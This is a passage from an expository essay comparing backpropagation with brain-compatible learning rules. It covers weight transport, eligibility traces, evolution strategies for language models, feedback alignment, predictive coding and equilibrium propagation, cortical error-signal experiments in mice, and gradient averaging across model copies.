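so any rule that works must point at least partly against the gradient. The trouble is that the gradient for a synapse depends on events elsewhere. For u₂₂ it is 2(y − t) × v₂ × f′(a₂) × x₂. The input x₂ and the state of the receiving neuron are available at the synapse. The strength v₂ belongs to a different synapse further on, and the mismatch y − t exists only at the output.

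The dependence on v₂ creates the weight transport problem. A computer reads v₂ from memory a second time and uses it to send the error signal back. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2024) points out that signals cross a chemical synapse in only one direction, because the transmitter is on one side and the receptors are on the other. Brains have many connections from later areas to earlier ones, but these are separate synapses with their own strengths. If W is the table of weights between two layers, the return path would need its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped. Whenever learning changed a forward synapse, its partner on the return path would have to change by the same amount. Weight sharing poses the same copying problem, but across thousands of synapses instead of pairs. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*,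 finds no biological evidence for such precise symmetry, though rough return weights are enough for some tasks.

Backpropagation also needs both positive and negative error signals, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. It could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, but a neuron that seldom fires has little room to do so. Separate groups of neurons could carry positive and negative errors, but the brain would still have to keep these errors separate from ordinary activity. If an error signal of 4 reached the second hidden unit as plain excitation, the unit's activity would rise above 0.5, and the gradient for v₂, which depends on that activity, would be wrong. A computer avoids this by storing the error and the activity in different places.

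The main neurons of the cortex receive much of their feedback on branches far from the cell body. Etter describes a circuit in which inhibitory cells stop those branches from influencing the rest of the neuron until a brain-wide learning signal lifts the block. This could let feedback guide learning without disturbing the forward signal, but it is still unclear how a circuit computes the errors.

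Timing is also a problem. A layer can't compute its activities until the earlier layers have computed theirs, or its error signals until the later layers have computed theirs. Ororbia and colleagues call these dependencies forward and backward locking. The backward pass also has to wait for the whole forward pass to finish. A computer can wait, but the input to a brain keeps changing. At roughly 100 steps a second, a signal takes a fifth of a second to cross ten stages and return. Hinton's estimate of the number of fixations in childhood implies that the eyes rest on one spot for about the same time. By the time an error got back to the early visual areas, they might be processing the next view, and a synapse would then combine the error from one image with the activity from another.

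### Learning from events in the past

Many errors result from something that happened much earlier. To assign credit in a recurrent network, a program treats each time step as another layer with the same weights and applies the derivation above, which researchers call backpropagation through time. For a single unit with the state

sₜ = w × sₜ₋₁ + xₜ

and an error at the last step T, each step back multiplies the error signal by w, and

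gradient for w = δ_T × s_T₋₁ + δ_T₋₁ × s_T₋₂ + …

Each term needs the state from that moment, so the program has to store every state and go through them from last to first. If a brain worked at 100 steps a second, it would have to store 60,000 states for every neuron to learn this way from a ten-minute conversation. Rats do replay recent sequences of places in the hippocampus, sometimes in reverse, but nobody has shown that this replay carries error signals to all the synapses involved.

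Even on a computer, backpropagation has trouble with long gaps. If w, the multiplier at each step, is 0.5, an error signal shrinks to about a millionth of its size in 20 steps, and if w is 1.5, it grows more than 3,000-fold. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025), nobody now uses the plain recurrent network in practice because of the shrinking, known as vanishing gradients. Gated networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) can set the multiplier close to 1. With a multiplier of 0.99, an error signal keeps 82% of its size after 20 steps.

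Transformers give the error a shorter route. In the attention step, the output at position t is a weighted average over that position and all the earlier ones,

output = p₁ × value₁ + p₂ × value₂ + … + pₜ × valueₜ

where each value is a list of numbers computed from the word at that position. The scores p add up to 1 and depend on how well each word matches what the current position is looking for. If a name 5,000 words back has a score of 0.3, then 0.3 of the error signal at the current position goes straight to that name. The distance makes no difference. The signal passes through as many steps as the network has layers, which might be a hundred, however long the text. The scores themselves depend on weights, so backpropagation also works out exactly how the network should change where it looks.

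Irie and Gershman note that a transformer keeps a record of every earlier position, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of that length. Developers therefore set a maximum length, called the context window, and the network can't assign credit to anything outside it.

A brain may use eligibility traces instead. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, the synapse acquires a temporary chemical mark, which then fades. If a reward signal such as a burst of dopamine arrives in time, the synapse changes in proportion to what is left of the mark:

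eₜ = λ × eₜ₋₁ + (activity of sender × activity of receiver)

change in strength = learning rate × reward signal × eₜ

If λ is 0.9 per tenth of a second, 35% of the mark remains after one second and 0.5% after five. This learning rule is local and needs no stored history, and Bredenberg and Savin report growing experimental support for this kind of learning. But the mark shows only that the synapse was recently active, so a synapse that helped receives the same reward signal as one that happened to be active at the same time.

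A trace can give the exact gradient if each unit's state depends only on its own previous state and its input, so that sₜ = r × sₜ₋₁ + w × xₜ. The effect of w on the current state is then eₜ = r × eₜ₋₁ + xₜ, which is an eligibility trace. Multiplying it by the unit's current error signal gives the exact gradient without going back through earlier time steps. Irie and Gershman note that networks of this type can learn efficiently as they go, though they can't perform some computations that fully recurrent networks can. Once units influence one another, as neurons in the cortex do a great deal, the program has to track the effect of every weight on every unit. A network of 1,000 units with a million connections would need a billion traces.

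### What exactness is worth

Trial and error would avoid most of these obstacles. The brain could change all its synapses slightly at random, then strengthen the changes if the result was better or reverse them if it was worse. Each synapse would need to register only its own change and one signal shared by all synapses.

To see how well this works, let gᵢ be the true gradient for weight i, and let a coin toss decide whether each weight goes up or down by a tiny amount ε. Write zᵢ = +1 for up and −1 for down. With N weights, the error changes by about ε(g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + g_N z_N). Dividing this by ε and multiplying by zᵢ gives an estimate of the gradient for weight i:

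estimate for weight i = gᵢ + zᵢ × (sum of gⱼzⱼ over all the other weights)

The second term averages to zero over many trials, so the estimate is right on average. In a single trial, however, the effects of all the other weights swamp the effect of this one. Suppose all six coins come up heads in the small network above. The error then changes at a rate of −2 − 1 − 2 − 4 + 4 + 8 = 3, so the estimate for every weight is 3, which has the wrong sign for four of the six.

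The variance of the estimate for one weight is the sum of the squares of all the other gradients. Adding this up over the N weights and averaging n trials gives

total variance = (N − 1)/n × (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²)

which agrees with a lemma that Malladi and colleagues prove for a similar kind of random change. For a billion weights and one trial, the noise is about 31,600 times as long as the gradient (the square root of a billion). Making the two equal takes a billion trials per update.

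The alternative is to make each step so small that the noise does no harm. In the worst case, the largest safe step is a billionth of the size that an exact gradient allows, so training needs a billion times as many steps. Each trial takes two forward passes, one with the random changes added and one with them subtracted, while a step of backpropagation takes the equivalent of three. A training run that takes one day with backpropagation would therefore take nearly two million years. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would need another 100,000 times as many steps.

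### Why trial and error still works in language models

Malladi and colleagues nevertheless used this method to fine-tune models with up to 66 billion weights, which means training an already trained model further on a particular task. With a single random trial per step, a model with 13 billion weights came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or did better, on 7 of 11 tasks. It did much worse on some of the others, scoring 69.6% against 83.9% on one test of drawing inferences from text. It took 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 backpropagation took, while the count above would suggest billions of times as many.

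Evolution strategies apply the same idea to a population. The program makes copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies on a task. It then adds the average of the random changes to the original weights, with each change multiplied by a positive or negative number according to how far its copy scored above or below the mean. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used only 30 for models with up to 8 billion weights. Its main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

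| Model (% of Countdown puzzles solved) | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

PPO and GRPO are standard methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers. They use backpropagation, but their gradients are noisy estimates too. The model writes several answers at random, each answer gets a score, and backpropagation computes exactly how to make the better ones more likely. The gradients are noisy because they depend on which answers the model happens to write. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies have an advantage because they introduce randomness once per answer, while reinforcement learning introduces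 it at every word. Their results show that exact gradients help less when the only feedback is a score at the end. We can infer little from these results about ordinary training on text, where every word provides its own error.

The success with so few copies still needs explaining, and the best explanation is that most of the noise lands where it does no harm. Suppose the error surface curves upwards in some directions and is flat in the others, and let c be the strongest curvature. A step of size η changes the error by roughly

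exact gradient: −η|g|² + ½η²c|g|²

random trial: −η|g|² + ½η²cr|g|²

where |g|² is the sum of the squared gradients and r is the effective rank, the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the strongest one. The first term is the gain from moving downhill and the second is the damage from overshooting. With the best choice of step, the random trial achieves about 1/r of the improvement. If all billion directions curve equally, r is a billion and the pessimistic count is right. If 100 directions curve strongly and the rest are flat, r is 100, and learning is only about 100 times slower.

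Malladi and colleagues proved a version of this, but measuring r in a large model would have taken too much computation. They inferred that r is small from studies of other networks and from the finding that fine-tuning can succeed by adjusting fewer than 200 numbers. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters. A trained model presumably has most of the necessary skills already, so it needs only a small adjustment to bring them out.

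Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles. For most of the run, all 30 randomly changed copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. With so many weights, the random changes all have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences still indicate which changes pointed in a useful direction. Averaging the changes then preserves the useful part and shrinks the noise by a factor of the square root of the number of copies. The improvement per step stopped growing at about 30 copies, even though the noise was still about 15,000 times as long as the useful part (√(7 billion/30)).

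The noise is easy to see in the weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks, and evolution strategies slightly outperformed GRPO on all of them when each task had its own 300-step run. The researchers also trained the model on the tasks one after another, with 100 steps each. If the movement were purely random, the distance travelled after T steps would be

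α × √(NT/n) = 0.00075 × √(4 billion × 100/30) ≈ 87

where α is the step size. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. After all four it was 173, close to the doubling that a random walk predicts for four times as many steps.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that random changes in billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular to the useful direction, and proposes searching only among combinations of directions already known to reduce the error. The geometry is right, but the plain method need not fail, because steps in a consistent direction add up in proportion to the number of steps, T, while random ones grow only with its square root. The random movement still does some harm. After the four tasks, the model of Hoy and colleagues had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO version had risen to 78.3%. On a test of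 following instructions, the model of Hoy and colleagues scored higher than the GRPO version, so the damage was not general.

Going by the number of weights alone, larger models should need more copies. But if trained models are easy to adjust because of what they already know, weaker models should need more, and there is some evidence that they do. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports school mathematics experiments in which a model with half a billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies and needed at least 32 to keep improving. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did about as well with 16 copies as with 64.

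Training from scratch is a harder test, because the model has no existing skills to bring out. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made large populations practical by building each random change from two short lists of numbers instead of a full table. They trained a small recurrent language model from random weights, using a population of 1,048,576 copies. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer with the same number of layers that was trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. The recurrent model scored 3.40 bits per character-sized unit and the transformer 3.58, where lower is better. Training the recurrent model took about 180 times as much chip time. A population of two, which corresponds to the method of Malladi and colleagues, did much worse. The recurrent model and the transformer had different designs,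 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning algorithm, and nobody has trained a large language model from scratch this way.

The advantage of an exact gradient is therefore far smaller than a billionfold when a network adjusts existing skills, and probably very large when it acquires new ones. An adult learning a new card game may have only a few things to adjust and a reward to guide the adjustment, so a brain could manage that with little more than trial and error. An infant learning to see or to understand speech has much more to acquire, so its brain needs either a great deal of inborn structure or a learning rule that follows the gradient much more closely than random changes do.

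## How close brain-compatible learning rules come to backpropagation

Several proposed learning rules follow the gradient far more closely than random changes do and avoid some of the steps in backpropagation that a brain seems unable to perform, though none avoids all of them. The best now come within about one percentage point of backpropagation's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs, but the tests on language are small and the results much worse. Recordings from mice suggest that neurons in the cortex receive individual error signals, as most of these rules require.

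### Separate weights for the return path

Backpropagation gives hidden unit j the error signal δ × vⱼ × f′(aⱼ), where δ is the error signal at the output and vⱼ is the weight from the unit to the output. A brain has trouble with vⱼ, because that synapse carries signals only forwards. Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed, puts a fixed random number bⱼ in its place:

δⱼ = δ × bⱼ × f′(aⱼ)

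change in uⱼᵢ = −η × δⱼ × xᵢ

Here η is the step size and uⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to the unit. At first these error signals are often wrong. In the earlier small network, δ was −2 and the hidden error signals were −2 and 4. If the random return weights are 0.5 and 1, feedback alignment gives −1 and −2 instead, so it pushes the second unit in the wrong direction.

The rule can still work because the forward weights adapt to the random ones. While the output is too low, δ is negative, and a unit with a positive bⱼ becomes more active. The forward weight vⱼ changes by −η × δ × hⱼ, so the extra activity makes it rise by more. While the output is too high, the unit becomes less active, and vⱼ falls by less than it otherwise would. Over time, vⱼ therefore tends to take the sign of bⱼ, which makes the error signals more accurate.

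A better solution is to let the return weights learn too. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, describe two ways of doing this. One adapts an algorithm that Kolen and Pollack published in 1994. The forward weight v and the return weight b receive the same adjustment A, and both also shrink by a small fraction λ at every step:

change in v = A − λv

change in b = A − λb

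If a forward synapse and its matching return synapse both lose a fraction λ of their strength at each step and both add the same amount A, the difference between their strengths is multiplied by 1 − λ each time. If λ is 0.01, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 500 steps. The change in each synapse doesn't depend on the other's strength. A is the product of an activity and an error signal, and both synapses can compute it if the forward and return neurons pass these two signals to each other.

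The other method, the weight mirror, works during pauses in learning, perhaps during sleep. The neurons in one layer fire at random, and each return connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. If two neurons with activities h₁ and h₂ feed a third with activity y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, then

average of h₁y = v₁ × average of h₁² + v₂ × average of h₁h₂

The last average is zero because the two neurons fire independently. The remaining term is proportional to v₁, so the return connection gradually comes to match the forward one.

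Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors. A return path learns to reconstruct each layer's activity from the activity of the next layer. Given the right answer at the output, it works out what the layer before should have been doing, and so on towards the input. Each layer then adjusts its own weights to get closer to its target. Because the reconstructions are imperfect, a version called difference target propagation adds a correction:

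target = activity + G(next layer's target) − G(next layer's activity)

where G is the return path. If the next layer is already on target, the last two terms cancel and the layer has nothing to change, however inaccurate G is.

### From small images to ImageNet

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested feedback alignment and target propagation on handwritten digits, small photographs (CIFAR-10) and full-size photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet). They used networks without weight sharing, chose designs that suited target propagation, and tuned each rule separately. Most rules did well on digits. The gaps grew on CIFAR-10, where one form of difference target propagation still roughly matched backpropagation in a fully connected network, and all the alternatives to backpropagation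 failed on ImageNet.

| Training rule | ImageNet test images correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, with weight sharing | 36.1 |
| Backpropagation | 28.6 |
| Feedback alignment | 6.9 |
| Difference target propagation | 1.7 |
| The same without any gradients | 0.7 |

Random guessing would get 0.1% right. Even backpropagation did poorly by the standards of the time, because the networks were small and most didn't use weight sharing.

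Target propagation fails partly because a category label contains very little information. The desired output is the same for every picture of a goldfish, so it gives little guidance on what thousands of hidden units should do for a particular picture. The usual version avoids the problem by computing an ordinary gradient for the second-to-last layer, which target propagation is meant to make unnecessary. When Bartunov and colleagues removed that gradient, results on CIFAR-10 got much worse. They regained part of the lost performance by giving the network 512 extra outputs that carried more detail about the image.

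A year later, Akrout and colleagues tested their return weights on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, standard convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers. They also tested sign-symmetry, in which each return weight has the same sign as the forward weight but not the same size.

| ImageNet test images correct (%) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 69.9 | 77.1 |
| Weight mirror | 69.8 | 76.6 |
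| Kolen-Pollack | 70.8 | 76.1 |
| Sign-symmetry | 60.8 | 66.2 |
| Feedback alignment | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Akrout and colleagues also measured the angle between each rule's error signals and those backpropagation would have produced. For a small step of a given length, the improvement is proportional to the cosine of that angle. With the weight mirror, the angle stayed below 25° in every layer, so each step achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement. With feedback alignment, it stayed above 80° in most layers, which corresponds to less than 18% of the possible improvement. Learning can evidently tolerate somewhat inaccurate error signals.

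These tests removed only one obstacle, the need to copy weights to the return path. The networks still shared weights across the image and kept positive and negative error signals separate from ordinary activity.

### Letting the network settle

Predictive coding deals with the backward pass itself. It began as a theory of the cortex, in which each layer tries to predict the activity of another and special error neurons register the difference. To train a network this way, the program runs it forwards, so that every activity matches its prediction, and then pulls the output towards the right answer. This creates an error at the output. All the activities now shift to reduce the sum of the squared errors across the whole network. If εⱼ is the difference between a hidden unit's activity and its prediction, and ε is the same difference at the output, then

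change in hⱼ ∝ −εⱼ + vⱼ × ε

The first term pulls the unit back towards its prediction, and the second moves it in the direction that would explain the new output. The unit comes to rest when εⱼ = vⱼ × ε, which has the same form as backpropagation's formula for the error signal. The weights then change by a local learning rule:

change in uⱼᵢ = η × εⱼ × f′(aⱼ) × xᵢ

Equilibrium propagation is a more general method that works for any system that settles into a state of lowest energy, including physical ones such as networks of resistors. It nudges the output slightly towards the right answer, lets the system settle again, and divides the resulting changes by the strength of the nudge.

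In the small network, a single nudge estimates the error signals to within about 10%. The hidden activities start at 1 and 0.5, and after a nudge of strength 0.01 they settle at 1.018 and 0.464. Dividing the changes by −0.01 gives error signals of about −1.8 and 3.6, compared with the exact values of −2 and 4. A second nudge in the opposite direction overshoots the exact values by a similar amount, so averaging the two estimates gives a closer result of −2.03 and 4.06.

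*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) proved that predictive coding can reproduce the gradients of backpropagation in almost any network, including convolutional and recurrent ones. In tests on images of house numbers, two sets of small photographs, classifying names, and predicting the next character in Shakespeare, its accuracy was almost indistinguishable from that of backpropagation. But the network needed 100 to 200 steps to settle for each update, and each step took about as much computation as a backward pass, so training the image networks took roughly 100 times as much computation as with backpropagation.

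Millidge and colleagues considered this figure misleading for a brain, where all the neurons can settle at once. Settling in parallel lets a brain do more work per second, but it doesn't remove the delay. At 100 steps a second, 100 settling steps take a whole second, several times as long as the eyes rest on one spot. Bartunov and colleagues thought any settling process would probably be too slow for a brain acting in real time. The recurrent networks also had to keep a copy of every earlier time step, so predictive coding doesn't solve the problem of learning from the past. Since vⱼ appears in the settling rule, the connection that carries the error back needs the same strength as the forward one, so a brain would have to combine predictive coding with something like a weight mirror.

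Neither method worked on anything as hard as ImageNet until *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026). Its ten-layer convolutional network, trained with nudges in both directions, had the right category among its top five guesses for 86.8% of test images, compared with 87.8% for backpropagation. Some of the differences between methods had not shown up on small images. On CIFAR-100, moving the output part of the way to the right answer and holding it there worked about as well as nudging, but on a shrunken version of ImageNet it worked much worse than nudging.

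Deeper networks are harder to settle. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, used predictive coding to train networks of up to 128 layers, though only to classify handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They found that the energy becomes very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The steep directions limit the size of a safe step, and small steps make slow progress along the flat ones. This imbalance gets worse as networks get wider or deeper, and as training proceeds. Their method keeps signals from vanishing or exploding on their way through the network, but it doesn't fix the imbalance. The imbalance may be less serious for a brain if a signal has only about ten stages to cross, roughly the depth of the network that Kerjan and colleagues trained.

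### The largest models

Some rules use no return path through the layers. One is the forward-forward algorithm, which Hinton proposed in 2022. It runs the network forwards twice, once on a real example, such as an image with its correct label, and once on a false one, such as an image with a wrong label. Each layer has its own score, usually the sum of its squared activities. Training adjusts the layer's weights to raise that score on real examples and lower it on false ones, without needing information from later layers.

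Direct feedback alignment sends the error at the output straight to every layer through fixed random weights, so the layers don't have to wait for one another. But a hidden unit's effect on the output depends on which other units are active, and a fixed weight can't reflect that. This problem grows with depth. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed weights with small side networks. Each one learns to predict the right label from a hidden layer's activity, and its gradient serves as the feedback for that layer. In a small image transformer on ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 0.7% to 66.3%.

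| Rule | Test | Rule's score | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight mirror (2019) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Equilibrium propagation (2026) | ImageNet, top five guesses | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Direct feedback with side networks (2026) | ImageNet, small transformer | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Forward-forward (2025) | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| Random probes (2026) | Text, perplexity (lower is better) | 387 | 150 |

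The forward-forward result comes from *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey that compares it with a standard ResNet-50. The survey distinguishes rules that carry an error signal back in some form from rules that use only information available within a layer or at a synapse. Every rule that comes close to backpropagation on ImageNet carries an error signal back.

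The result for side networks is less impressive than it looks, because Lin and colleagues split each network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Splitting a network into more modules lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a 32-layer network classified 55.4% of images correctly with four modules and 50.5% with sixteen, compared with 68.0% when backpropagation was used throughout.

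The text result comes from *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026), which trained a transformer with 16 million weights from scratch. The method is related to trial and error and estimates most of the gradient from random probes. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so a rise from 150 to 387 means much worse performance. Each step also took 3.2 times as long. GPT-3 (2020) had about 11,000 times as many weights.

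Direct feedback alignment has been used on much larger networks. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used it to train a transformer with 1.07 billion weights on film dialogue. But only 330 million of the weights received the feedback directly, and training still used backpropagation inside each block. The model could process only 24 word fragments at a time, and its training text had about 1.2 million of them, or one for every 900 weights. It learned to produce lines in the format of a script, with little logical connection between them. This shows that the method can run at that size, but is little evidence of whether it could train a capable language model.

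Predictive coding is further behind on language. Millidge and colleagues expected in 2020 that extending it to transformers would be relatively straightforward, but *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) said it was unknown whether predictive coding can train standard transformers.

### Bad rules, unsuitable hardware and poor tuning

A learning rule can perform poorly because the rule itself is bad, or because the hardware and settings suit backpropagation better. Plain feedback alignment is clearly a bad rule. When Akrout and colleagues changed only how the return weights were set in the same ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 1% to 77%. Forward-forward learning is probably a bad rule too, since a gap of 50 points is too large for tuning alone to explain.

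Equilibrium propagation nearly matched backpropagation when Kerjan and colleagues tested it on predictive coding networks. They chose these networks, which behave exactly like ordinary networks once trained, to allow a direct comparison. Earlier attempts to scale up equilibrium propagation used simulated physical systems, and nobody knew whether the rule or the systems were limiting its performance. The near match suggests that much of the difficulty came from the systems.

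The computing resources a learning rule needs depend heavily on the hardware. Graphics chips are built for large, dense multiplications and handle many small local updates badly. Al Mubasher and Awad think this is part of why backpropagation has remained dominant. Bartunov and colleagues couldn't test direct feedback alignment on ImageNet because the return weights did not fit into a chip's 16 gigabytes of memory.

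Wang and colleagues built a device that scatters laser light to multiply the error by a huge random table. It performs 1,500 trillion operations a second on less than 30 watts. The language model still took about 20 hours to train, compared with two hours for backpropagation on a graphics chip, because the device can handle lists of a million numbers and the model's lists had only about 1,000. For a network with 96 layers of 3,080 units, the two methods took about the same time.

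Better hardware would not remove every source of slowness in predictive coding. The steep and flat directions that slow it down are a property of the network, and Innocenti and colleagues argue that they would affect other kinds of hardware too. But some of the slowness came from inefficient simulation. Kerjan and colleagues cite a reformulation that solves for the errors instead of the activities and reaches the same solution more than 100 times faster.

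Tuning can change which learning rule performs better. When Wang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 1.3 billion weights to predict temperatures, backpropagation did much worse than optical feedback, which they attributed partly to settings that suited the optical method. In the small text model, tuning backpropagation separately cut its perplexity from 150 to 75.5, almost as large an effect as the difference between the two rules. Researchers have also spent decades choosing network designs that work well with backpropagation. Gaps of a point or less on ImageNet could easily come from differences in tuning and network design.

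Spikes are not a major obstacle either. Al Mubasher and Awad list a network that classifies 85.7% of ImageNet images correctly using spiking units, which communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. It learns by a version of backpropagation that treats the spikes as if they were smooth.

### Error signals in the cortex

None of this shows that a brain uses any of these rules. To find out, researchers need to know what error signal a given neuron should receive. They usually can't determine this, because nobody knows how one neuron among millions contributes to a movement or a decision.

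Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by defining each neuron's contribution themselves. They connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a pattern of stripes on a screen. Activity in one group turned the stripes towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned them away. The mouse got a reward when the stripes reached the target. Six mice learned the task, mainly by reducing the activity of the second group.

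The researchers used a microscope to record each neuron both near its cell body and far out on its dendrites (its incoming branches), where much of the feedback arrives. They measured whether each dendritic response was stronger or weaker than expected from the response near the cell body. If the brain broadcasts a single signal, the dendrites of helpful and unhelpful neurons should react in the same way when the stripes get closer to the target, whereas individual error signals should make them react in opposite ways. In all six mice they reacted in opposite ways, with the dendrites of the helpful neurons responding more strongly while the error was shrinking and those of the unhelpful neurons while it was growing.

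When the researchers then activated inhibitory cells that suppress the far branches, the opposing signals disappeared and learning was disrupted. The study, led by Mark Harnett, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Harnett told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from chemicals such as dopamine is inefficient because all the neurons get essentially the same signal.

This is the best evidence so far that the cortex solves credit assignment neuron by neuron, but it doesn't show that the cortex uses backpropagation. The dendritic signals depended on whether the error was rising or falling, while the error signals in standard backpropagation depend on the error itself. The dendritic signals were also faint. Using the dendrites of all the recorded neurons, a program could predict whether a trial would succeed with only 57% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Francioni and colleagues don't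 know where the signals come from, or how much they change synapses rather than help with the task at that moment, since suppressing the dendrites could disrupt either.

The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is training units that affect the output only through other units. Most units in a network are of this kind, but the chosen neurons controlled the stripes directly, like units in the last layer. Other neurons whose activity resembled that of either group did show the same pattern in their dendrites, but their similar activity could have caused this.

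Error signals are easier to find in the cerebellum, a separate structure that helps refine movements. *Cerebellar involvement in an evidence-accumulation decision-making task* reports that 82% of the recorded Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellum's outer layer, were more active after a wrong choice than after a rewarded one. They responded to errors on both the left and the right. So individual cells in at least one part of the brain receive error signals, but this is little evidence of how the cortex trains its deeper stages.

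### A rule that may need fewer examples

The rules so far are judged by how closely they match backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the brain may use a better method, which they call prospective configuration. The network first settles into the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity permanent. This happens naturally in predictive coding networks when the output is fixed at the right answer rather than nudged slightly toward it.

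In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it can't hear the water because its ear is injured, but it can still smell the salmon. Suppose that seeing the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and that all three weights are 1. The correct outputs are now 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

The only error is in the predicted sound, so backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden unit to the sound and the weight into the hidden unit by equal amounts. Lowering the weight into the hidden unit also weakens the prediction of the smell, which was correct. The predicted smell falls half as much as the predicted sound.

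With prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at ⅔, a compromise between its own prediction of 1 and the two outcomes. At that level it predicts too little smell, so the weight to the smell rises while the other two weights fall. As a result, the predicted smell drops by only about 0.014 for every 0.1 drop in the predicted sound.

Song and colleagues reported that prospective configuration learned better than backpropagation when a network had few examples, saw them one at a time or faced a changing task. They also found that it reproduced patterns of learning from several experiments on people and animals. Backpropagation would repair the damage to the smell association on later trials, so the advantage should matter most when trials are few. It would therefore help an animal much more than a language model with trillions of words to learn from.

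The evidence for the advantage comes from small networks, and nobody has shown it on anything like ImageNet. The predictive coding network that did well on ImageNet used slight nudges, which make the rule behave almost exactly like backpropagation. But that result is for accuracy after training on more than a million photographs, so it doesn't settle which rule learns more from the first hundred.

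### Two possibilities for the cortex

If the cortex approximates backpropagation, exact gradients give machines only a modest advantage. Error signals that are 25° off reduce progress per step by about a tenth, and pauses for mirroring or time spent settling might reduce progress by a few times as much. Unlike the slowdown from trial and error, these losses need not grow with the number of synapses. Most of machines' lead in factual knowledge would then come from something else, such as the amount of data they train on. The mouse recordings make it more plausible that the cortex approximates backpropagation, because they are evidence against it relying on a single broadcast reward.

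If the cortex doesn't approximate backpropagation, its learning rule could be much worse or better. If it is much worse, machines would have a large advantage in acquiring new abilities, and inborn structure or well-chosen experience would have to explain how children learn so much from so little. A better rule, perhaps something like prospective configuration, would mean machines learn by a worse method and make up for it with data and computation. AI developers could then gain a great deal by finding out how the brain learns.

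## Learning from many copies at once

Copies of an artificial network can pool their weight changes, while each brain can learn only from its own experience, whatever learning rule the cortex uses. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Using many copies shortens the calendar time that training takes, but in practice extra copies beyond a certain number hardly help. The earlier example, in which 1,000 copies cut training from 1,000 days to one, assumed that every extra copy is equally useful.

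### Averaging the gradients

The pooling that Hinton described is called data parallelism. The copies average their gradients and all take the same step, so they are identical when they start the next set of examples.

With K copies and b examples each, the average is

(1/K) × [(1/b) × sum for copy 1 + … + (1/b) × sum for copy K] = (1/Kb) × sum of all Kb gradients

The right-hand side is the gradient that a single machine would compute from all Kb examples together. The examples used for one step are called a batch, so K copies are equivalent to one learner with a batch K times as large.

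In the earlier example of a network with a single weight, two copies would both start with a weight of 0.5. The first copy gets an input of 2 with a right answer of 3, which gives a gradient of −8. The second gets an input of 1 with a right answer of 2, which gives 2 × 1 × (0.5 − 2) = −3. The average gradient is −5.5, so with a multiplier of 0.05 the weight in both copies changes to 0.775.

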